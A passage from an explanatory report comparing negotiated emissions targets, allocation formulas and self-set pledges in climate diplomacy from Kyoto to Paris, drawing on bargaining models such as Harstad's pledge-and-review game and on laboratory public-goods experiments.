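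Milkoreit asks why governments celebrated in Paris in 2015 what they had rejected in Copenhagen in 2009, when the core of the two texts was so similar. She credits Obama's work in between. His negotiators built cooperation with China and developed the review procedures, and his policies at home made American promises more credible. This work probably explains much of the success in Paris. But governments had accepted nearly the same pledges in Cancún within a year of Copenhagen, before most of it was done. Better chairmanship and more time to read the text seem to have been enough for a temporary arrangement. Obama's diplomacy better explains why governments later made that arrangement permanent.

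### The proposal to judge pledges in advance

Work on allocation formulas continued after Kyoto. Scientists spent years on Brazil's method for calculating responsibility for past warming, and a London group, the Global Commons Institute, promoted "contraction and convergence", under which emissions per person would converge on the same level worldwide. Governments never used either to negotiate targets. In 2013 Brazil made a much more modest proposal, that the UN's scientific panel on climate change develop a method for measuring historical responsibility. Governments could have consulted it when choosing their own pledges, but developed countries opposed the proposal.

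The most developed proposal of these years combined a formula with self-set pledges. Campaigners called it the Equity Reference Framework. In its version, which it called a "principle-based reference framework", the African Group (2013) set out three steps:

1. Governments would determine the total effort needed to meet the temperature goal, including money for poorer countries.
2. They would estimate each country's fair share of that effort from its historical responsibility, current capability and development needs. Several indicators would measure each of these, so the result would be a range.
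3. Each country would propose its own commitment, and an international process would assess it against both the global need and the country's range before it became final.

Suppose some indicators assign a country 8% of the global effort and others 12%. A pledge of 9% would fall within that range. A pledge of 5% would be visibly too small, but the country could still refuse to raise it. The African Group wanted initial commitments by December 2015 and the assessment immediately afterward.

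*The Equity Review* (2013), published by Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, insisted that the framework was "not about a 'formula'". This is only half convincing, because the framework turned indicators into national shares and so was a formula in most respects, except that countries would not have to follow the result. Campaigners had good tactical reasons to avoid the word after the experience of the 1990s.

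South Africa, Kenya and Gambia, which spoke for the least developed countries, called in June 2013 for a process to develop the framework, according to the network's *Towards Consensus on Equity* (2013). Campaigners reported in *Looking for Ambition in Warsaw and Beyond?* (2013) that governments also agreed, at least in words, that the convention's principles would apply to the new agreement and needed "no reinterpretation". They could all agree to this because each could keep its own interpretation. The African Group asked for a formal agenda item in Warsaw to compare methods, which would have ended the ambiguity.

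Governments did not adopt the framework in Warsaw or afterward, but they kept discussing the broader idea of examining pledges before Paris. The EU wanted an assessment of whether the pledges added up to enough, and the United States wanted time for countries to comment on one another's drafts, though without a fairness formula. China and India opposed a review of their pledges, and governments dropped the idea in Lima. Governments instead asked the UN climate secretariat to report on the pledges' combined effect and let each country explain why it considered its own pledge fair and ambitious.

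This episode is the best evidence that disagreement over fairness was a separate cause. The framework was advisory and let each country set its own number, so fear of binding caps cannot fully explain why governments refused it. Many of them evidently didn't want an official calculation of their fair share, even one they could ignore. Developed countries could expect to score badly on historical responsibility, and China could expect its capability score to rise every year. It is harder to say how much this disagreement mattered compared with reluctance to do more, because a government that wants to do little also has reason to dispute the indicators.

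### Rival explanations

In 2010, when governments could still have returned to negotiated targets, Hare and colleagues thought the Copenhagen Accord could either lead to a stronger binding system or begin that system's breakdown. They expected that year's legal choices to determine the outcome. The weakness of the early pledges fits their argument that deep cuts depend on binding, reciprocal commitments. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that monitors climate policy, estimated before Paris that the pledges would still lead to at least 2.7 °C of warming.

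Bodansky accepted that the Copenhagen pledges were inadequate but asked whether a Kyoto-style agreement would have produced anything better. He reasoned that governments willing to do more in a reciprocal deal should have offered to, and he found little sign of this outside the EU, which had promised to raise its cut from 20% to 30% if others joined in. He slightly understated such offers, since Norway, Australia and New Zealand also made larger ones that depended on a global deal, and Japan made its whole target conditional on one. But the United States and China, whose offers mattered most, made no such conditional offers. Bodansky (2016), *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, described the agreement as a "Goldilocks solution", weak enough for the key states to accept and, he hoped, strong enough to have some effect.

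Falkner argues that the Paris Agreement removed the fight over how to divide emissions cuts by letting governments set their own. He adds that the agreement mostly formalized a change already under way within countries. The number of climate laws and policies worldwide rose from 426 in 2009 to 804 by the end of 2014, while the price of solar panels kept falling, so more governments had something to pledge. The timing is consistent with his account, but cheaper technology should have made binding targets easier to accept too. The domestic change therefore helps explain why governments reached an agreement in 2015, but it explains less well why they chose self-set pledges.

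The political scientist David Victor argued in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that governments can promise policies much more reliably than emissions levels. Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer, whom Falkner cites, see the Paris Agreement as a way of linking bargaining between countries to politics within them. Although all three preferred pledges, Milkoreit counts them among those who doubted that the agreement would be effective. The economist Bård Harstad has since built a bargaining model to explain the move from Kyoto to Paris.

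Critics think the largest emitters got the agreement they wanted. Ciplet, Roberts and Khan called the Copenhagen Accord "highly inadequate and starkly inequitable", and the same complaints apply to Paris, which has the same basic design. Radoslav Dimitrov concluded that Paris met all the key demands of the United States. *The Paris Agreement—China's Kind of (International) Order?* argues that the design also suited China, because the country could gain international status from its domestic campaign against pollution. The negotiating record supports these critics on who gained, since the United States and China avoided the binding targets that the EU and the most vulnerable countries had wanted.

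Falkner, who defends pledges, agrees with their critics that no one could force the major powers into drastic cuts. He treats this as a constraint that a sensible treaty must respect, while the critics see it as an injustice that the treaty made permanent. They disagree mainly about whether a tougher agreement without the largest emitters, or a longer fight to bring them in, would have been better for the countries most at risk. Leal-Arcas (2011), in *Top-down versus Bottom-up Approaches for Climate Change Negotiations*, expected no breakthrough until the United States, China and India were ready. The joint announcement of 2014 supports his view, although he had in mind a stronger agreement than the one those countries backed.

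### Whether formulas failed

Governments never adopted a global formula, so the move to pledges was not a response to one that had failed in practice. Kyoto's targets came from countries' own offers, as Jordan, Huitema and colleagues (2018) also point out in *International Governance*. Its problems are therefore evidence about negotiated binding targets, and they provide almost no evidence about how a formula would have performed.

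Some of those problems might even have been smaller under a formula. For example, a rule based on recent or projected emissions would probably have given Russia a stricter target than the undemanding one it insisted on, although Russia might then have stayed out.

Governments rejected formulas for setting targets in 1997, and in 2013 and 2014 they rejected formulas that would only have informed or judged their pledges. Decisions required consensus, and the two largest emitters opposed any outside authority over their numbers. These rejections are good evidence that a global formula was unacceptable in those years, but not that it would have cut emissions less than pledges did, because a government may reject a formula precisely because it would require larger cuts.

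## What bargaining models predict about targets and pledges

Economists using bargaining models disagree about whether pledges produce larger cuts than jointly negotiated targets. In Bård Harstad's model, pledges can lead to larger total cuts because more countries take part, but this advantage disappears when only a few countries matter. Thomas Eichner and Mark Schopf changed some of his assumptions and found that Kyoto-style bargaining often does better. These models mostly treat countries as identical. Every allocation formula would give identical countries equal shares, so the models are little help in predicting how a formula would perform.

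### Free riding and self-enforcing agreements

Governments are tempted to free ride because a cut in emissions benefits every country, but only the country that makes it pays for it. No world government can force a country to join a treaty or comply with one, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member can gain by leaving or cheating. The economist Scott Barrett studied such agreements in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he showed that they tend to be either small or shallow, since many countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it.

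Members can deter a country from leaving only by threatening to stop cooperating themselves, and the threat is credible only if they would rather stop than carry on without that country. Suppose each country that cooperates gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, at a cost to itself of 3.5. If four countries cooperate, each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they stop. The country that left then gains nothing, when it would have gained 0.5 by staying.

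With 200 countries and the same cost, each country gains 196.5 if all cooperate. If one leaves, the other 199 still gain 195.5 each by continuing, so their threat to stop isn't credible, and the country that left gets a benefit of 199 without contributing. The threat would be credible if cooperating cost each country 199.5, but full cooperation would then gain each country only 0.5.

*International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, applies this reasoning to existing treaties. Its example of a success is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which has just four members. The Montreal Protocol is an apparent counterexample, since nearly every country joined it and it is phasing out the most harmful ozone-depleting chemicals. Barrett points out that it gives countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members, and that Kyoto had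 no similar restriction.

### Harstad's pledge-and-review game

Older models usually assume that the countries in an agreement bargain jointly. Each proposal covers every member's cut, so a government can offer more on condition that others do too. If the members are identical, these models standardly predict that they will choose the cuts that are best for the group, as if each cared about the others' interests as much as its own. Harstad models Kyoto as joint bargaining. This fits the United States, which made concessions at Kyoto, better than it fits Russia, which did not.

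To represent Paris, Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, designed a different game:

1. Every country proposes its own cut, and only its own, at the same time as the others.
2. Each country then accepts or rejects the whole set of proposals.
3. If everyone accepts, the agreement takes effect. If anyone rejects it, there is a delay and the countries start again.

If governments in this game knew exactly how patient the others were, each would pledge only what it would have done anyway. A country could pledge slightly less than the others expected, because they would rather accept a small shortfall than wait for another round. The same reasoning applies to any pledge above the level the country would choose out of self-interest.

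Countries in Harstad's model pledge more than that because they are unsure how the others will react. An election or a recession may make a government unusually willing to delay, and nobody can predict this perfectly. A smaller pledge therefore risks losing the whole agreement for a while. Each country raises its pledge a little to reduce this risk, which makes the agreement more valuable and gives every country a further reason to protect it.

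The result is the same as if each country placed some weight on the other members' interests, but less than on its own. Harstad calls this weight w. Joint bargaining among identical countries corresponds to w = 1. In the pledge game, w is below ½ under fairly ordinary assumptions about the uncertainty, and it is close to zero when there is little uncertainty.

The game matches the first step of the Paris procedure well, because countries chose their own numbers. It matches the second step less closely, because no government voted on the other countries' pledges in Paris, and governments had dropped the idea of examining them beforehand. A government that disliked the pledges could still refuse to join, or later fail to comply, and Harstad also uses those risks to explain why w is above zero. But the "review" in his game is a decision to accept or reject, unlike the expert reports that follow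 a Paris pledge.

### A worked example

A simplified example, close to the one-shot model in Harstad (2024), *On International Cooperation*, shows how a lower weight can produce larger total cuts. N identical countries each gain b from every unit cut anywhere in the world, and each pays a²/2 to cut a units itself. A country acting alone cuts b units, because cutting more would cost it more than b per extra unit.

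Suppose m countries form a coalition. Each member counts its own gain of b from another unit of cuts, plus w times the gain of each of the other m − 1 members. It therefore cuts b(1 + w(m − 1)), while countries outside the coalition still cut b.

A member that leaves would go back to cutting b. The other m − 1 members would each cut wb less than before, because there would be one fewer country whose interests they took into account. Leaving has two effects on the country's payoff:

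- It loses benefits. Its own cut falls by wb(m − 1), and the others' cuts fall by the same amount in total. Each unit is worth b to it, so it loses 2wb²(m − 1).
- It saves costs. Its cost falls from b²(1 + w(m − 1))²/2 to b²/2, a saving of wb²(m − 1) + w²b²(m − 1)²/2.

Staying is at least as good as leaving if the benefits lost by leaving are no smaller than the costs saved. Dividing both by wb²(m − 1) gives 2 ≥ 1 + w(m − 1)/2, or m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

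With joint bargaining, the limit is three members, a standard result in this literature. With w = 0.1, the limit is 21 members. The table assumes that an indifferent country stays in.

| Countries | Procedure | Members | Cut per member | Total cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | No agreement | 0 | – | 30b |
| 30 | Joint bargaining (w = 1) | 3 | 3b | 36b |
| 30 | Pledges (w = 0.1) | 21 | 3b | 72b |
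| 3 | No agreement | 0 | – | 3b |
| 3 | Joint bargaining (w = 1) | 3 | 3b | 9b |
| 3 | Pledges (w = 0.1) | 3 | 1.2b | 3.6b |

With 30 countries, members cut 3b each under both procedures. A pledging country gives less weight to each of the other members than it would under targets, but there are 20 of them instead of two. The advantage of pledges therefore comes entirely from higher participation. With three countries, everyone joins under either procedure, so pledges only make the cuts smaller. In this example, pledges produce larger total cuts than targets with at least nine countries. Anyone applying the result to frontier AI would first have to determine how many states matter there.

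With 30 countries, neither procedure comes close to solving the problem. If every country took full account of the others' interests, each would cut 30b, for a total of 900b. Pledges achieve 8% of that total and joint bargaining achieves 4%.

The example also helps explain why many economists dislike pledges. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole called the strategy "completely inadequate" in 2015. The model supports their criticism if membership is fixed, because a lower weight can only reduce cuts. The criticism is weaker if countries can stay out. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) also found that members who cooperate only partially can form large coalitions, which can grow over time.

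The limit of three members, however, depends on the assumption that when one country leaves, the rest stay. Harstad notes that if a country expects its departure to lead others to leave, coalitions of five or eight can also be stable. Eight members bargaining jointly would bring total cuts in the example to 86b, more than the 21 pledging members achieve, although the same expectation could also enlarge the pledging coalition.

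### Harstad's explanation of the move to Paris

Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining: From Kyoto to Paris*, extended the model to explain why governments preferred targets in the 1990s and pledges in the 2010s. Countries in this version also invest in renewable energy, and some are "committed", meaning that they will take part whatever the procedure. EU members are his main example, because they can't easily opt out of an environmental agreement on their own. These committed countries do better with pledges when they are few and there are many other countries worth attracting.

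Harstad argues that both conditions held more strongly after Kyoto. China and other emerging economies had become much more important to any climate agreement. By his count, seven countries from Kyoto's developed group declined to take part in its second period, so fewer countries were committed.

To illustrate, he sets w at 1 for Kyoto and at 1/97 for Paris, the value at which about 195 countries would join. With these values, the committed countries prefer pledges only if there are at most 28 such countries. Kyoto had 37 countries with targets, and the EU had 28 members in 2015.

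The model can also explain why developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto going. Suppose eight of the 30 countries in the worked example are committed. Under joint bargaining they would cut 8b each, and total cuts would be 86b. The eight would still prefer pledges, because each would then cut only 3b and 13 other countries would join them. The other 22 would prefer joint bargaining, which produces larger total cuts and requires no extra cuts from them.

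Harstad uses the same reasoning to explain why the Paris pledges are not legally binding. A country that cheats saves the cost of its cut at once but loses the others' cooperation later. In a simple version of his model, joint bargaining is self-enforcing only if governments value the next period's payoff at least half as much as the present one. For pledges with w = 0.1, they need to value it only a twentieth as much. Legal force therefore matters more when the promised cuts are deep. Barrett thinks compliance is a smaller problem than keeping countries in the agreement, because any threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving will also stop it from cheating. Harstad replies that cheating can be more tempting than leaving, because the others keep making their full cuts until they notice.

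Harstad's account explains several differences between Kyoto and Paris, but it covers only those two treaties, and he designed the model with both in mind. He also chose w for Paris to match the number of countries that joined, so the match isn't evidence for the model. With w = 1, the model predicts that only three countries would have taken part in Kyoto, and Harstad has to assume that the others were committed for reasons outside the model.

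The growing importance of China, one part of his explanation, fits the timing, but the other part, the loss of committed countries, fits less well because most of it came after the Copenhagen Accord. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the role of the US Senate.

### Why Eichner and Schopf favor Kyoto-style bargaining

Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, represented the two procedures as Harstad did but reached a different conclusion. They found that every country would be better off under Kyoto-style bargaining for a wide range of assumptions about costs and patience.

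Their model relies on the hold-up problem. Countries negotiate over emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in green energy. A country that has already invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so it can expect the others to ask more of it in the next round. It therefore invests less as a new round approaches. Countries can avoid this by signing a long agreement.

The hold-up problem also gives members a way to punish a country that leaves. If the coalition expects the country to return, it may sign only a short agreement in the meantime, and its members then invest less. This raises emissions, which also hurts the country that left. Leaving is therefore less attractive, so a large coalition can hold together even when it bargains jointly and asks for deep cuts.

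In the 2020 version of the paper, Eichner and Schopf considered only cases in which 37 of the world's 197 countries join under joint bargaining and 195 join under pledges. Their rule for a member's effort is the same as in the worked example, so the results can be compared in the same units. Under joint bargaining, with w = 1, each of the 37 members cuts 37b, and the world total is 1,529b. Under pledges, with w = 1/97, each of the 195 members cuts 3b, and the world total is 587b. Members are better off under joint bargaining whenever the weight on others under pledges is below 0.0174.

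Eichner and Schopf attribute their disagreement with Harstad to the cost of green investment. In his model, this cost depends only on how much a country invests in a given period, while in theirs it also depends on how much green capacity the country already has. But the two models agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since in Harstad's own illustration 37 committed countries would also prefer joint bargaining to pledges from 195. They differ mainly in what keeps the 37 together. Harstad assumes they are committed and that their number can fall, whereas Eichner and Schopf derive a coalition of that size from the threat of a short agreement.

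That threat is hard to find in Kyoto's history. When the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries kept the five-year period they had already agreed on. In Eichner and Schopf's model, a stable coalition also signs an agreement that lasts forever, but no climate treaty has set permanent targets. And Kyoto's targets were surely much less ambitious than those in the model. Their result is a good reason to doubt that pledges are always better, but it is weaker evidence that Kyoto itself was better than pledges.

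### Negotiating one common price

In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014), the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that governments negotiate one common carbon price instead of a separate emissions target for each country. When targets are separate, each country has a reason to argue for a lenient one for itself. But a government that argues for a lower common price is arguing to lower it for everyone, which would also reduce other countries' emissions cuts. Weitzman calls this a "countervailing force" against free riding.

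In the worked example, a country choosing only its own cut would choose b. A country choosing one cut for all 30 would choose 30b, because the other 29 would match each extra unit it cut, and it would gain 30b from each. Since the countries are identical, choosing a common cut is the same as choosing a common price, and the total cut reaches the full 900b.

Weitzman's proposal also avoids much of the argument over shares. In *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, he assumes that each country keeps the revenue from its own carbon price, so governments don't have to divide valuable emissions permits among themselves. Countries would still bear different costs, and a poor country might want compensation.

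When countries differ, they will want different prices. Weitzman suggests setting the price by majority vote, weighted by population. This price would be close to the efficient one if the median benefit per person from cutting emissions is close to the average. Suppose three countries with equal populations value each unit of cuts at 1, 2 and 9. The median is 2 and the average is 4, so with the cost function of the worked example, the vote would set the price at half the efficient level.

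A common price settles what members will agree to, but a country can still refuse to join. In the worked example, a common cut chosen by the members has the same effect as joint bargaining with w = 1, so the coalition would again shrink to three members. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people behave this way when they negotiate common rules.

### Trade benefits reserved for members

One way to keep countries in an agreement is to give members a benefit that others can't have. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would face lower tariffs. Harstad argues that the real value of such a benefit is in letting countries bargain more ambitiously without losing too many participants, rather than in attracting more members.

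The worked example shows why, if trade benefits are measured in the same units as the other payoffs. If each member received a trade benefit worth 31.5b², ten of the 30 countries would stay in a jointly bargained agreement, and total cuts would be 120b. Under pledges, the same benefit would bring in all 30 countries, and total cuts would be about the same, at 117b.

A larger benefit could not improve the pledge agreement further, because every country would already have joined. Under joint bargaining, a benefit worth 161.5b² would keep 20 members in the agreement and raise total cuts to 410b. That benefit is more than four times the 38b² that a member of the 21-country pledge agreement gains compared with having no agreement.

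Harstad sees few other incentives that governments could use. He thinks economic sanctions are hard to sustain because they are costly for the countries that impose them, and that large cash transfers face too much political resistance. Access to markets may therefore be the most practical option. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, but it restricted trade in a fairly narrow group of chemicals and products. Almost everything countries trade is made or transported using fossil fuels, so a climate club would probably have to restrict far more trade to have a similar effect.

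## Laboratory experiments on pledges, reviews and common rules

In laboratory games, people who make unenforced promises cooperate little more than people who make none, even if they grade one another. Binding pledges increase cooperation, but only once everyone has accepted them. In the two experiments that compared separate pledges with a common rule, the common rule produced larger contributions or deeper cuts. No experiment has directly tested an allocation formula against pledges.

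Most of these experiments use a version of a public goods game. Suppose four players have €10 each, and every euro a player puts into a common fund pays 50 cents to each of the four. A contributor loses 50 cents on each euro, but the group as a whole gains. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with €20. A player who keeps the €10 while the others contribute everything ends with €25. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they expect others to, and their contributions usually fall over repeated rounds as they meet free riders.

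### Pledges that nobody enforces

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) modeled a game on the Paris procedure. The players were 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 and 15 expensive chips worth €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed 50 of its 100 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points. An expensive chip above 50 therefore cost its owner €1 and returned an expected €0.45 to each player, or €2.25 to the group.

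Each player proposed a group target, pledged an amount, and then contributed in two steps. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools. Depending on the treatment, they did this before contributing, between the two steps, or at the end.

Reviews held before or after the contributions raised the average proposed target from 79 chips to about 92, and pledges rose with the targets. Contributions responded less. They were 19% higher with a review at the end than without one, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. Reviews held before the contributions had no significant effect on them.

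When players graded before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades for higher pledges. At the end, they gave better grades for higher contributions, and if two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got the worse grade. Such grading could encourage cautious pledges, but it did not in this experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review may help slightly and does no harm, but that governments also need other kinds of agreement, such as agreements on individual gases.

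All of these groups made pledges, so the experiment measures the effect of reviewing pledges, not of making them. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) included groups without pledges. In the study, 371 people recruited at the National University of Singapore played online in groups of three. In each round, players chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points per unit, unless a disaster wiped out their earnings. If the group produced Q units, each player's risk of disaster was (Q/100)². Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60% risk. The best level for the group was 19.2 units each, with a 33% risk.

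After three ordinary rounds, some groups continued as before. In others, each player pledged a ceiling for the next three rounds, the group approved the pledges by majority vote, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. Some of these groups also fined members for producing more than they had pledged. The researchers ran all three versions with and without peer evaluation, in which players awarded reputation points and the winner had a tree planted in their name.

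Average production was between 23.2 and 24.0 units in all six treatments, with no significant differences. With pledges alone, 85% of players joined the agreements, and members kept to their pledges 90% of the time. But only a third of the pledges were below what the player had produced in the first three rounds. Fines raised compliance to 98% without making the pledges more ambitious. The researchers warn against focusing on formal compliance at the expense of climate targets. Their results are a good reason not to treat high compliance as evidence that pledges reduce emissions.

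Other experiments mostly produced similar results. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that neither pledge-and-review nor starting with easier tasks to build trust improved cooperation. Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, found that a review raised pledges but not necessarily later contributions, much as Barrett and Dannenberg had. Players pledged cautiously when they did not yet know what contributing would cost them.

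A pledge may still help if others have reason to believe it. *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Goeschl and Soldà 2024) matched pairs of online participants with a third player who was either more or less trustworthy, and varied whether the pair could tell which. Only trustworthy players could use their pledges to increase cooperation. This fits Milkoreit's account of how Obama prepared the way for Paris.

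### Pledges that take effect once everyone accepts them

In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) got a more encouraging result from a game in which accepted pledges were binding. They tested a simplified version of Harstad's model with 310 people in Auckland. Participants played 20 rounds in pairs, with a new partner drawn at random each round. Each player had 12 units and could contribute any even number of them. A player who contributed x while the partner contributed y earned 12 − x + ¾(x + y).

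One group of subjects played this game without pledges. The others each made a pledge and then voted on the two pledges. If both partners accepted them, the computer carried them out. If either refused, each got a fallback payment instead. In one treatment the fallback was always 12, the amount a player started with. In the other two it was randomly 6 or 18, and players learned which before pledging in one treatment and after pledging in the other.

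The vote protects a generous player. Someone who contributes all 12 units while the partner contributes nothing earns 9, and the partner earns 21. A player who sees such a pair of pledges can vote no, and under the fixed fallback each player then gets 12.

| Treatment | Predicted average contribution | Actual average contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pledges | 0 | 2.6 |
| Pledges, fixed fallback | 0 to 2 | 5.5 |
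| Pledges, random fallback known in advance | 2 to 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Pledges, random fallback learned later | 9 to 12 | 3.3 |

Players earned about 10% more in all three pledge treatments than without pledges. With the fixed fallback, contributions did not decline over the 20 rounds, although they usually do in public goods games. The researchers attribute this to conditional cooperators being able to test each new partner without risk.

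These results support pledge-and-review but not Harstad's explanation of why it works. In his model, countries pledge more because they are unsure how others will react, yet uncertainty did not raise contributions here. Uncertainty should have led players to pledge everything, in case their partner had a high fallback. But partners with a high fallback quite often accepted poor offers, even though this cost them money, so pledging little was less risky than the theory assumes.

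These experiments disagree mainly because pledges were binding in some and not in others, and a pledge that can be broken gives the other players little protection. In Lippert and Tremewan's game, nobody had to pay until both partners had agreed, and then neither could back out. Players in the Singapore experiment could reject the pledges by majority vote, but a member could still exceed a pledge, or stay out after the others had approved the agreement. The fines affected only players who had chosen to join. The games also differ in other ways, such as group size, and a deal is probably easier to reach with one partner than with two.

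Lippert and Tremewan think their results show that the Paris procedure may be useful. But governments do not vote on one another's Paris pledges and have no legal duty to meet their own, so Paris is closer to the games in which promises were not enforced.

### One rule for everyone

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) found in a larger experiment, reported in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, that enforcing each player's own pledge is not enough. They put 500 people into groups of four at a laboratory in Munich. In most groups, members had different amounts of money and benefited differently from the common project. Players first decided whether to take part in negotiations, then exchanged proposals for three minutes, and finally chose how much to invest.

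Players negotiated in one of three ways. With individual commitments, each player set only their own amount. With a "complex common commitment", everyone taking part had to agree on a list with a separate amount for each person. With a uniform commitment, each player proposed one minimum for all, and the lowest proposal became the rule. Only some groups had to keep their commitments. The table gives contributions as a percentage of the best level for the group.

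| What players negotiated | Took part, with enforcement | Contributions, with enforcement | Contributions, without enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual commitments | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each player | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 82% | 83% | 52% |

Enforcement raised contributions by only 11 percentage points when players set their own amounts, because one player's commitment gave the others no reason to match it. Under the common minimum, enforcement raised contributions by 31 points. Weitzman's "countervailing force" discouraged low proposals, and high proposals were safe because the rule could never require more of one member than of the others.

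The common minimum didn't drive players away, although the bargaining models suggest it might. But a coalition of three, the size those models often predict, would be 75% of a group of four. The participation rate of 82% is therefore weak evidence about whether a common rule could keep 30 countries in an agreement.

The groups that negotiated separate amounts failed mainly because they couldn't agree. Only 43% of their negotiations ended in a deal, although those deals were ambitious, averaging 87% of the best level. In other groups, all four players were identical, so an equal split was the obvious solution. In those groups, negotiating separate amounts did as well as negotiating one minimum, with contributions of 58% and 57% respectively.

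Schmidt and Ockenfels liken the negotiation over separate amounts to Kyoto, though they acknowledge that countries there eventually chose their own caps. The players had no formula and had to haggle over every number, so the failure of their negotiation isn't evidence against allocation formulas. If they could have agreed on a formula, it might have given them an obvious solution like the one identical players had. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a proportional rule may suit some problems better than a uniform amount, for example contributions to a climate fund in proportion to GDP or past emissions, but they leave that to future research.

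Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt tested the idea in a more realistic setting in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (2022). They held six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland with 120 student delegates and 24 chairs. At each conference, two committees of ten delegates represented the same nine countries and the EU. One committee set a non-binding common goal and let each country choose its own binding cut. The other negotiated a single carbon price. A table in the delegates' briefing converted prices into emissions; for example, $120 a tonne meant a 40% cut. The researchers assumed that countries voting against the final resolution would increase their emissions by 40%.

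Averaged over 2030, 2040 and 2050, emissions fell by about 20% in the price committees and 5% in the others. The difference in the average was not statistically significant, but the difference in 2050 was. In 2030 emissions were about 8% higher under both procedures. In the price committees, 93% of delegations voted for the resolution, compared with 80% in the others. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia offered their votes in exchange for a lower price, which helps explain the high participation and the weak early cuts.

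The United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia made larger cuts under the common price, but the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia made larger cuts when they chose their own. Some delegations in the price committees offered to go beyond the common minimum, but the researchers did not count these offers.

The comparison also favored the price committees in two ways. They were told that countries had already agreed to have a common price, which might be the hardest step in actual talks, and that a border tax on carbon would accompany it. The committees that negotiated individual cuts had no such penalty for outsiders, so part of the difference in participation may come from the tax.

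### Unequal players and the division of a cap

Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, studied a problem closer to an emissions cap. In most of their groups, two rich players started with £30 each and four poor players with £10 each. These sums stood for both wealth and emissions. Each player stated how much of their sum they wanted to keep, and the group succeeded if these amounts totalled no more than £60. The limit fell by £10 after every two failed rounds, until it reached £30. Groups that failed eight times kept a tenth of their money.

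Every group had agreed by the end of the fourth round when all six players started with the same amount, compared with between 70% and 80% of groups when some players were richer. Grandfathering, a flat 40% cut, would have let everyone keep 60%. In the first round, poor players asked to keep 67% on average and rich players 60%, so the rich offered only somewhat larger percentage cuts. The set-up may have encouraged this, because players had no history of past emissions to argue about.

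In some treatments, the rich or the poor players could first agree on a binding limit to their own demands. These side deals did not clearly improve the chances of success. Rich players showed more restraint in the groups that succeeded in the first two rounds. On average, 1.7 of the two rich players in these groups asked to keep no more than 60% in the first round, compared with 0.9 in the other groups. Restraint by the poor made no significant difference. This is partly because each rich player held three times as much as a poor one, so their restraint had a larger effect, as it does for large emitters.

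Differences between players also make reviews less effective. Koch and Lange found that when costs were uncertain, a review helped only groups whose members all faced the same costs. Reviewers graded others mainly on how much they contributed and tended to ignore what those contributions cost. Such reviewers would probably give poor grades to a country that found cuts expensive, even if it had made a large effort.

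### Repeated rounds and the ratchet

*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) tested a version of the Paris ratchet with 368 people playing online in groups of four. In each of five rounds, players had 100 units to keep or contribute. Some made one decision per round, and others could build up their contribution in five smaller steps. In half the groups, a ratchet prevented players from contributing less than they had in the previous round.

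| | One decision per round | Five decisions per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a ratchet | 31.5 | 59.5 |
| With a ratchet | 28.7 | 58.4 |

The figures are average contributions per round. Taking small steps nearly doubled contributions, because players could see whether others were contributing before they risked more. The ratchet made no significant difference. When players made one decision per round, those who knew they could not cut back later began more cautiously, contributing 21 units in the first round, compared with 46 without the ratchet.

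By the last round, however, those players were contributing 36 units under the ratchet and 11 without it. The ratchet might have done better overall in a longer game, unless players had then started even lower. Software strictly enforced the ratchet in the laboratory, whereas no one can force a government to strengthen its Paris pledge. Governments therefore have less reason to start low, but the Paris ratchet also does less to hold them to their promises.

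### When players know where the danger begins

People can keep unenforced promises when they would clearly lose by breaking them. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and each chip contributed again paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

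The obvious solution is for each of the ten players to contribute fifteen chips, which costs each player €6. If nine players do this and the tenth contributes nothing, the tenth saves €6 but loses €15. Everyone therefore wants to contribute if they expect the others to, so players mainly have to coordinate.

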